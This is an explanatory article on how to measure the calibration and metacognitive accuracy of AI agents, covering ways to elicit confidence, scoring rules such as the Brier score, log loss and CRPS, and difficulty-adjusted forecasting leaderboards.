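# Measuring calibration and metacognitive accuracy of AI agents in forecasting and decision tasks

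## What is measured, and why accuracy does not show it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks such as editing code, booking travel, answering research questions or forecasting events. Metacognition is the agent's monitoring of its own knowledge and performance, and its use of that monitoring when it acts. Most measurements start from the agent's confidence, which is the probability it expresses, in words, numbers or behaviour, that its answer is right or its attempt will succeed.

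Doing a task and judging how well one has done it are different abilities, and testing the first reveals little about the second. If a benchmark reports that an agent gets 70% of its answers right, a user still cannot tell whether a particular answer is correct. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system may perform well without being well calibrated about the reliability of its own conclusions. An agent can also perform poorly but be well calibrated, for example if it fails 95 of 100 tasks and gives each a 5% chance of success.

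*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer deciding whether to give a coding agent a login bug to fix. She asks a second agent, built on the same model, to estimate the chance of success. Its estimate is 72% before the coding agent has written anything and 78% midway through. A reviewer of the finished patch estimates 92%, and another reviewer, instructed to look for problems, estimates 85%. The patch fails. This one failure is little evidence of overconfidence, since an outcome with an 85% chance fails to occur about one time in seven. But across 100 programming tasks, reviewers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches an average 73% chance of being correct, and only 35% were.

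### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist John Flavell brought the word "metacognition" into use in the 1970s. His examples included noticing that you are having more trouble learning one thing than another, or that you should double-check a claim before accepting it as fact. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) introduced a structure that much later work borrows. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. The paper also separates prospective judgments, such as whether you will remember something, from retrospective ones, such as whether your answer was right. This distinction applies directly to agents, which can give a confidence before or after a task.

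One experiment they describe shows how poor monitoring leads to poor control. Experimenters told participants to study each item on a list for as long as they liked, until they were sure of recalling it perfectly. On the later test, participants recalled 49%, because people who think they have learned something stop studying. Each person got only one study session per item, so the figure may not hold for repeated study. A coding agent makes the same kind of mistake when it stops testing because it believes its patch is finished.

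Nelson and Narens also treated a person giving self-reports as an imperfect measuring device, to be studied for its distortions as well as its correct readings, the way an optician studies a telescope. Researchers can treat an agent's "90% confident" the same way. They can check how often the model is right when it gives that number without first settling whether the number describes anything going on inside the model.

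*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is the early landmark for language models and uses two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. The models were small by present standards, with at most 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options. Kaddour and colleagues later extended P(IK) to agents, as the probability that a whole sequence of file edits, commands and test runs will end in a working fix.

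*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, lists metacognition as one of ten cognitive faculties, separate from reasoning, memory and problem solving. It divides metacognition into self-knowledge, monitoring and control. Monitoring includes "confidence calibration", the ability to estimate accurately how likely an action is to succeed or a response to be correct. The framework also lists metacognition among the areas where existing benchmarks have large gaps.

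In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and note that many papers use the word for any loop in which a model rereads its output and revises it. This is a weak sense of the word, because a model can improve an essay on second reading without accurately judging how good it is. To measure self-assessment, a researcher needs a judgment from the agent and an outcome to compare it with. Because 100 of the 130 problems in the MEDLEY-BENCH test deliberately have no single right answer, Abtahi and colleagues score how sensibly a model revises its beliefs, and do not claim to measure whether its confidence is accurate.

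### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. Overconfidence is the mean stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, and a negative value means underconfidence.

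If two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and each succeeds on 50, an accuracy benchmark ranks them equal, even if one is much better calibrated than the other.

| Agent | Stated chance of success | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| B | 30% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns every attempt a 50% chance of success and half of them succeed. But its forecasts are uninformative, since anyone who knew its overall success rate could have produced the same 100 numbers without looking at the tasks.

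Agent B gets its numbers wrong at both levels, by 10 points each time. Its average stated probability is 60% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. But suppose the user has time to check only half the work. With B, she checks the 50 tasks marked 30% and accepts the rest, and 10 failures slip past her. With A she has to choose which 50 to check at random, and can expect to miss 25. B's fault is also easy to repair once somebody has noticed it: subtract 10 points from everything it says, and it becomes calibrated at 80% and 20%. No such correction helps with A, whose numbers never contained any information about individual tasks. (How heavily B's inflated numbers should count against it depends on the scoring rule.)

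Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a more extreme, hypothetical case. Someone taking a general-knowledge test gets 60% of the answers right, and she gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, and the answers she calls 80% likely are never right. Yet her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found a milder version in real models, which they trained to predict P(IK) on trivia questions and then tested on arithmetic, code and story completion. The predictions still helped considerably to separate what a model could answer from what it couldn't, but they were badly calibrated.

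Terminology differs between fields. Fleming and Lau call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and list "reliability" among its other names, but in the literature on scoring forecasts, "reliability" usually means calibration.

Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the success rate, can be zero even when an agent is badly calibrated. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 50 tasks and 10% on another 50, and succeeds on 25 in each group. Its average confidence and its success rate are both 50%, so its overconfidence is zero, but each confidence it stated was 40 points away from the success rate for that group. The agent also has to state its confidence on each task, rather than rate its ability at a kind of task once for comparison with its results. Fleming and Lau observe that a person who overrates their memory on a scale of one to ten may be reluctant to admit weakness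 or may be unaware of it, and a single rating is not enough to distinguish the two.

Accuracy also distorts these measures. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task but succeeds on only 60% is overconfident by 30 points. If its developer improves it until it succeeds on 90%, its calibration becomes perfect, even though it has learned nothing about itself. Accuracy affects measures of discrimination too. Fleming and Lau note that the same person will seem to have better insight on an easy task than on a hard one, and that someone guessing blindly between two options can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because the right ones are only lucky. Measures of metacognitive efficiency are designed to correct for this by judging discrimination relative to what the agent's performance makes possible.

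### Four skills

Judging the reliability of its own answers requires several skills of an AI agent, and each needs a separate test. The most basic is giving calibrated probabilities. For example, a purchasing agent might assign an 80% probability to a supplier's parts arriving by Friday. If parts arrive on time in about 80% of the cases where it assigns that probability, its user can rely on the estimate when planning.

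A self-forecast is an agent's stated probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. The engineer with the login bug wanted this kind of estimate. The probability concerns the agent's own performance, so the agent must consider its own weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the task.

Counterfactual reasoning concerns what would happen if something were different, and it can be about the world or about the agent itself. For example, a pricing agent may have to say how many customers would leave if the company raised its prices by 10%. Past months with high prices are a poor guide if the company only ever raised prices when demand was strong, so the agent has to separate the effect of the price increase from the effects of whatever usually accompanies high prices. An agent that refused a customer's refund may instead have to say whether it would have granted the same request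 if the customer had written more politely. The examiner can check that answer by running the agent again on the altered message.

Decision optimality is whether the agent acts well on its own beliefs. Suppose an AI travel agent estimates a 30% chance of missing a tight connection. Missing it would cost the traveller $400, and a later flight costs $60 more. By the agent's estimate, the tight connection has an expected loss of $120, so it should book the later flight if only money matters. Booking the tight connection would be a bad decision given that estimate, even if the traveller caught the flight. If the true risk was only 5%, booking the later flight was still the right decision given the agent's estimate, and the mistake was in the forecast.

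The DeepMind taxonomy covers most of these abilities. It puts calibrated confidence under monitoring, an agent's knowledge of its own limits and behavioural tendencies under self-knowledge, and the use of either to change course under control. Reasoning about causes in the world comes under problem solving and, strictly speaking, isn't metacognition. In practice it belongs with the others because an agent needs to know what its actions will do in order to choose between them, and its confidence in a plan can be no better than its understanding of the plan's effects.

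There is some evidence that a model can have one of these skills and lack another. Liu and colleagues conclude from the studies they survey that models often have usable information about how likely they are to succeed but fail to change their behaviour in response. Abtahi and colleagues compared 35 models and found that, within a family, larger models tended to be better at evaluating reasoning but were not consistently better at control, meaning the ability to adjust strategy and resist unjustified pressure. Those scores rest partly on a judge model's ratings and come from problems that mostly have no right answer, so they are suggestive at best about confidence itself. Still, they make it risky to assume that an agent that scores well on one skill will have the rest.

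### Why forecasting events is a special case

Most tests of confidence collect both an answer and a confidence level. For example, an agent asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" and adds that it is 95% sure. The examiner marks the answer, then compares the confidence with the mark. But when an agent is asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates by March and says "70%", the probability is itself the answer, so there is no separate answer to mark.

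A forecasting score reflects both how much a forecaster knows about the world and how well it judges the limits of that knowledge. Suppose three forecasters predict 100 yes-or-no events, half of which happen. The first knows nothing about the individual events, is aware of that, and says 50% each time. The second has studied the subject and gives 90% to one half of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other half, of which 5 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it knows more. The third has the same information as the second but says 99% and 1%. It scores worse than the second only because it is overconfident. Under the usual scoring rules, it still beats the first comfortably, even though the first judged its own ignorance accurately. A ranking by score alone would therefore put the third forecaster above the first without showing that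 the third is overconfident.

Kadavath and colleagues distinguish questions about the world from questions about the model. Whether the central bank will cut rates is a question about the world, because the outcome is the same whoever makes the forecast. P(True), the probability that an answer the model proposed is correct, also concerns the world, since whether "Canberra" is correct does not depend on which model proposed it. P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, concerns the model, because two models can differ in what they know and give different estimates that are both right. Kadavath and colleagues caution, however, that a model trained to predict which questions it can answer may only be learning which questions are hard for everybody.

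## Getting a usable confidence from an agent

Before scoring a confidence, an examiner has to obtain one. There are five common ways, and they need different access to the model.

| Method | What the examiner does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Asks for a probability or a rating | Text replies |
| Yes or no | Asks "Can you solve this?" | Text replies |
| Token probabilities | Reads how probable the model made each piece of text | The model itself, or an interface that reports the probabilities |
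| Agreement | Asks the same thing many times and counts matching replies | Text replies, some randomness, and a budget for repeats |
| Behaviour | Offers a choice, such as answering or opting out | Text replies and control of the stakes |

### Stated numbers and yes-or-no answers

Any model that produces text can state its confidence as a number, which needs no conversion before scoring. But the number varies with things other than the chance of being right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Correct answers received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than plausible wrong answers to the same questions. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the standard form received 11.4 points more than a listed alternative, although both were correct. The models did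 better on answers they had produced themselves, with an average AUROC of 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, and guessing would give 0.5.

Some examiners ask for confidence in words instead of numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The examiner assumes these values, so a model that uses "very low" for a 10% chance is scored as if it had ruled the answer out.

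Asking for a yes or no avoids the question of scale, but it loses all degrees of confidence, and a model that habitually says yes can appear to have self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether they knew the answer to a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked the question itself. Gemini 3 Flash said yes 96% of the time, and its yes or no matched its actual result on 91% of questions. It answered 93% correctly, so it would have matched more often by always saying yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know the answer to 18% of the questions, but it got 82% of those right.

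### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An examiner can use these probabilities to turn a yes-or-no answer into a graded confidence. Park and colleagues divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". P(True) similarly uses the probability of the word "True".

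The other option is to score the answer's own tokens. If an answer has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, a common score is their geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L), which keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long. An answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes this kind of score as a measure of fluency, which reflects how expected the wording is as well as how good the answer is. A model may put all its probability on answers that name Canberra and still split it between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which lowers the score of each.

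The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.15 when the answer followed the question alone and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, which took the score from clearly worse than the model's stated confidence to slightly better. They recommend reading the probabilities under the same prompt in which the score will be used.

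The good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found for token probabilities may not carry over to chat models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of six open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. ECE is the average gap between confidence and success rate when answers are grouped by confidence. On multiple-choice questions, it rose from between 0.04 and 0.10 before the training to between 0.11 and 0.42 afterwards in the usual chat format.

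Many commercial models don't offer these probabilities. A user on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message stating that the interface does not support them with reasoning models, though GPT-5.1 still returned some (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*). Even where they are available, a model that reasons at length may have settled on its reply before it writes the final word. Moran and Whiting (2026) point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that recovering the uncertainty would then take several samples of the reasoning.

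### Agreement between repeated samples

If a model gives the same answer in 18 of 20 attempts, the examiner can treat 90% as its confidence. This measures how much the model's answers vary from random sampling. It fails when the model has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer every time. It also requires a rule for deciding which answers match, which is easy to write for capital cities but hard for software patches that fix the same bug with different code. Drawing 20 samples takes much more compute than drawing one, and the estimate is still imprecise. If the true share is 50%, its standard error is 11 percentage points.

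The same technique can also be used for yes-or-no judgments. Moran and Whiting asked a model the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as the confidence estimate. Across seven model-benchmark pairs, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. On three of six benchmarks, a simple statistical classifier did better using features of the question and of the model's reasoning, such as hedging words. The classifier had the advantage of training on known outcomes, but the result suggests that a yes or no leaves out usable information from the reasoning behind it.

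### Behaviour

An examiner can also infer an agent's confidence from whether it chooses to withdraw an answer, ask for a hint or, in the Delegate Game, pass the question to someone else. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) had 20 models answer questions and then decide whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The measure is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, which was 39 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

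This method fails when a model makes the same choice for nearly every answer. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, almost all of them correct. These models' confidence may still have varied from answer to answer, but always on one side of the threshold for switching between keeping and withdrawing.

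Poorly chosen stakes can hide them too. In another part of Cacioli's battery, a correct direct answer earned full credit, a correct answer after a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it doesn't adjust its strategy in advance. But it earned 91% of the available credit, so it must have been right on about nine questions in ten, and answering directly was usually the best choice. A useful test needs questions hard enough, or stakes high enough, to make it a close decision whether to answer, take a hint or decline.

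Choices also reflect an agent's attitude to risk, not just its confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 50%. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 saw more of its results, it cut its acceptance rate to about half, while its stated probabilities fell much less. The researchers attribute the difference to risk aversion. Judging the model's confidence by its refusals alone would therefore have overstated the drop.

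### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very few of those numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. An older Gemini model gave similarly high confidence in coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, where its estimates before starting averaged 99%.

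Clustering makes binned measures such as ECE unstable, because most bins are empty and the result depends on where the edges fall. For GPT-5.2 on one benchmark, Dai and Wang calculated two ECEs from the same replies, 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Clustering also produces ties. If a success and a failure both get a confidence of 100, AUROC scores the pair as 0.5, the same as a random guess. If two-thirds of an agent's work is marked 100, a user with time to check half of it has to choose some of that half at random.

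Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale of 0 to 20, on which every model they tried had higher metacognitive efficiency than on 0 to 100. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of GPT-5.2's apparent improvement in ECE came from the binning. On the shorter scale, its ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins of equal size.

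Their efficiency figures also have problems. Each figure is a ratio of two discrimination measures calculated from the same table of confidence against correctness. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli argues that on open-ended questions such a ratio stays near 1 by construction and does not measure efficiency. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the top confidence value to more than half of its wrong answers, which limits its AUROC to about 0.64 on each of the three question sets, but the reported average is 0.79. It's reasonable to try a 0 to 20 scale in a pilot, but not to assume that it is better.

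The evidence against unusual ranges is stronger. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models' replies stayed near the top. The middle 90% of one model's replies covered only 3% of the range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the limits. At least 58% of each model's replies were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 permitted values are.

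### When to ask, and whom

An estimate before the attempt can help a user decide whether to start, one during it can help her stop a failing run, and one afterwards can help her decide what to check. The examiner also has to decide what the agent may see at each point. Kaddour and colleagues let the agent read the code beforehand but not run or change it, so that it could not try out a solution. They also asked for estimates during the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Nobody knows where those points fall until a run has ended, so a live system needs a different rule. Barkan and colleagues asked after every tool call, that is, each time the agent ran a command or opened a file.

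The agent that did the work has the full history in its context, including failed attempts left out of the final version. The context also includes its own answer, which alone can raise its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models' confidence was higher when the answers appeared as their own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal ratings. The experimenters had inserted every answer, right and wrong, so the models had done no work that could justify the difference. Presenting an agent's answer as part of the user's message is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

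A fresh copy of the model sees only what the examiner gives it, but it is likely to share the original's mistaken beliefs. Kim and Kang did not tell models who had written an answer, and the models still rated their own wrong answers 4 points higher than another model's wrong answers. Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished software patches. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own model's patches 23 points higher than those of other models, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Reviewers were overconfident in every combination, so changing the reviewer does not remove the overconfidence. A reviewer's estimate also does not show whether the agent that did the work noticed its own difficulties, and it depends on the reviewer's instructions, such as whether it is told to look for bugs.

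### Models that solve the problem while predicting

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply. When a user asks whether they could solve a problem, they may try to solve it in the chain of thought and then report whether they succeeded. The reply is no longer a prediction, and producing it may take as much compute as the attempt the user was deciding whether to request.

Moran and Whiting found this while comparing 20 models in pairs to test whether the model that was more confident about a question was also more likely to get it right. Among models of similar accuracy, this held only on one set of mathematics problems, and only when a reasoning model was paired with a non-reasoning one. The replies showed that this was because the reasoning models were often working out the answers. To detect this, the researchers built a tool that scores each reply on its length, mathematical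 notation, signs of computation, numbered steps and phrases that announce a solution. The tool is rough and requires access to the reasoning, which some companies hide.

Letting a model solve a problem before it states its confidence does no harm if the user only wants to know how far to trust the answer. Moran and Whiting note that other researchers see the better calibration that reasoning models achieve this way as a strength. But solving first spoils a test of whether a model can assess its abilities without using them.

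One remedy is to switch reasoning off, as Barkan and colleagues did for their 1,140 short programming tasks by setting the reasoning allowance to zero. The examiner should also require the model to reply with only a number, or it can work through the problem in the visible text. However, the results then describe the model in a mode that people may not use for difficult work. A model might well predict better if it could think about a task without finishing it, and Barkan and colleagues call the lack of reasoning a significant limitation.

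The alternative is to leave reasoning on and choose tasks too long for the agent to solve just by thinking. Barkan and colleagues used 499 repairs to real software, with up to 70 tool calls for each. An agent can still plan much of a repair while it reads the code, but it has to run the repair to know whether it works. Such tasks are slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, a single attempt could take 15 minutes. On 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates before starting had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75), so they may have been no better than guessing. This approach also doesn't work for studying trivia or short mathematics problems, and the tasks will have to get longer as models improve.

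### A short procedure

1. Fix the wording in advance, along with the scale, the moment of asking and what the agent may see. For token probabilities, record the complete prompt that precedes the answer.

2. Test several wordings and report all the results. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found stated confidence less stable when they reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the request for an answer (0.913 against 0.986 on their robustness score). *Look It Up* (2025) tried two wordings with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries and got correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Compare the averages as well, because a wording that adds ten points to every number leaves the correlation at 1. Agreement on one task is no guarantee for another: *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tried only two variants and found that the wording mattered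 in some settings, especially on questions about common misconceptions.

3. Record refusals and unusable replies, and note which tasks they came from. In a pilot where Dai and Wang did not insist on whole numbers, about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90". Kim and Kang lost about 10% of one model's replies on one set of questions, where long answers often hit the length limit before the model reached its probability. If the missing replies come mostly from hard tasks, the remaining ones make the agent look better than it is.

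4. Check that the agent uses the full scale, by looking at how often each value occurs and by including some items that should get a very low number. Kim and Kang supplied answers that belonged to entirely different questions, and these received 18% on average. If an agent gives 95% even to items like these, change the scale or the method before running the main test.

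## Choosing a scoring rule

A scoring rule combines an agent's probabilities and the outcomes into a number. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, and strictly proper if any other statement gets a worse expected score. Using a proper rule matters even if the agent doesn't know the rule, because an improper one can rank an agent that exaggerates above an honest agent with the same information.

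The Brier score is strictly proper. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of q. The forecaster pays (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only p. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected score. The second term is the expected score that an honest forecaster still receives because the event is uncertain.

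Suppose a purchasing agent correctly estimates that a supplier's parts have an 80% chance of arriving by Friday. Its expected Brier score is 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

Absolute error, the distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, can reward an agent for overstating its confidence. An agent that believes an event is 80% likely can expect an error of 0.32 if it says 80%, but only 0.20 if it says 100%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that this holds in general. The expected absolute error is a straight line in p, so it is always lowest at 0% or 100%, unless the true probability is exactly 50%.

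Plain accuracy counts the forecasts on the right side of 50%, so it scores 51%, 80% and 100% the same and neither rewards nor penalizes exaggeration. It does reward exaggeration when the scored answer is drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. If a model's 80% belief in "yes" is well calibrated, answering "yes" 80% of the time makes it right 68% of the time, while always answering "yes" makes it right 80% of the time. *SanSi* (2026) makes this point about training, arguing that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one "trains the answer, not the probability".

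*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, names two gaps that make a proper score worse. The information gap is the difference between the best probability that all available documents support and the best probability that the agent's search results support. The reporting gap is the difference between that second probability and the probability the agent states.

### Brier or logarithmic?

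The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q, so the score is strictly proper. The two rules penalize mistakes differently.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
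| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between probabilities near 0% or between those near 100%, which is a problem for rare events. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of deleting a user's data. One coding agent puts the risk at 1% and another at 0.1%. The second agent's expected Brier score is less than 1% worse, because the penalty depends only on the size of the gap, and the gap between 0.1% and 1% is the same size as the gap between 50% and 50.9%. Its expected log loss is 25% worse (0.070 against 0.056).

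Under log loss, one wrong answer given with full confidence makes the average infinite. This is a practical problem with language models, which often report 100% confidence. Evaluators usually clip the confidence, treating 100% as a slightly lower value, but the score then depends largely on the value they choose. For the answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence in Dai and Wang's tests, of which 79% were right, the average log loss would be 0.97 if 100% were clipped to 99% and 1.45 if it were clipped to 99.9%. The Brier score would be 0.21 without clipping.

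For most tests, the Brier score is the safer default, especially if some outcomes may be mislabeled, since a single wrong label can dominate the log loss. Log loss is better when the purpose of the test is to assess rare failures. In that case, the examiner should set the clipping limit in advance and publish it.

Neither score means much without a baseline. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25. For questions with four options, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses a baseline of 0.1875, the average score for guessing at random with 25% confidence. A score of 0.20 is therefore better than the baseline on yes-or-no questions but worse than the baseline on four-option questions.

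### Forecasts of numbers

Some questions ask for a quantity, such as how many days a delivery will take. The agent can answer with a probability for every possible value, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to such answers. Let F(x) be the probability the agent gives to the result being x or less, and let y be the actual result. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

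where the bracket is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the examiner asks "Will it be x or less?" for every x, scores each answer with the Brier rule and adds up the results.

Suppose an agent thinks a delivery is equally likely to take two days or four, and it takes four. Between two and four days, F is 0.5 and the bracket is 0, so the CRPS is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 days. It would also be 0.5 days if the delivery took two. If the agent had said only "three days", it would have scored 1 day either way, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. Using absolute error does no harm here because the agent is free to state a spread.

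The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so an average over delivery times in days and revenues in dollars will mostly reflect the revenues. An examiner who combines such questions has to rescale the scores first, and the choice of scale affects the agents' ranking.

### Scoring the hundred tasks

Agent A from the first section gave each of its 100 tasks a 50% chance of success and succeeded on half. Agent B succeeded on 40 of the 50 tasks it gave a 90% chance and on 10 of the 50 it gave a 30% chance.

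A's Brier score is 0.25 on every task. For B, the tasks marked 90% contribute 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5, and the tasks marked 30% contribute 10 × 0.49 + 40 × 0.09 = 8.5. The total is 17 over 100 tasks, so B's average Brier score is 0.17.

To see where B's 0.17 comes from, an examiner can use a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces it, like the Brier score itself, to weather forecasting. It applies to forecasts grouped by stated probability:

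Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the success rate in each group, so lower is better. B is 10 points off in both groups, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate. B's groups succeed 80% and 20% of the time, against 50% overall, which gives 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate and equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So B scores 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17, and A scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

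| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 | B |
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.535 | B |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.01 | A |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | B |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | A |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |

Correcting B's overconfidence would remove the reliability term from the decomposition, but it would improve B's score only from 0.17 to 0.16. B's ability to tell likely successes from likely failures already improves the score by 0.09, nine times as much.

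An examiner who reported only ECE, which isn't a proper scoring rule, would rank A first for repeating its average success rate. AUROC ignores calibration and depends only on the order of the probabilities, so B would still get 0.80 if it said 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 30%. Both measures help explain a Brier score, but neither can replace it.

B has the lower Brier score but the worse calibration, so it is also a mistake to read the Brier score as a measure of calibration. *ConfidenceBench* does this when it describes lower Brier scores as indicating better calibration.

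The uncertainty term makes Brier scores misleading for comparing agents that face different tasks. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than B's, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it completes from those it fails.

### Scores on leaderboards

Forecasting leaderboards have this problem. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models and people on yes-or-no questions about real events. New models keep joining and answering new questions, while the superforecasters they compete with, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, answered theirs in July 2024.

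In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the institute's solution, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on that question. For questions from prediction markets, the estimate is the market's Brier score. For questions generated from datasets, such as whether a share price will rise, a statistical model estimates difficulty by splitting each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question.

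Subtracting the market's score keeps the rule proper, because the forecaster can't change the market's forecast. It also doesn't affect the ranking when everyone answers the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, makes this point by calling a forecaster's edge over the market "Brier in disguise".

When forecasters answer different questions, the adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 market forecasts, Dominus (2026) found that it isn't. When the market's Brier score rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. An average forecaster can therefore improve its adjusted score just by getting questions on which the market scored badly. Dominus estimated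 that this effect changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, so it doesn't seem to distort the comparison between people and models.

Lack of overlap is the bigger worry. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so they can be compared only through other models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this extrapolation gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. In the institute's own simulations, which Dominus reports, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier score. That is a good reason to adjust, though a simulation can't show that the assumptions hold for real questions.

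In March 2026 the institute began publishing its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

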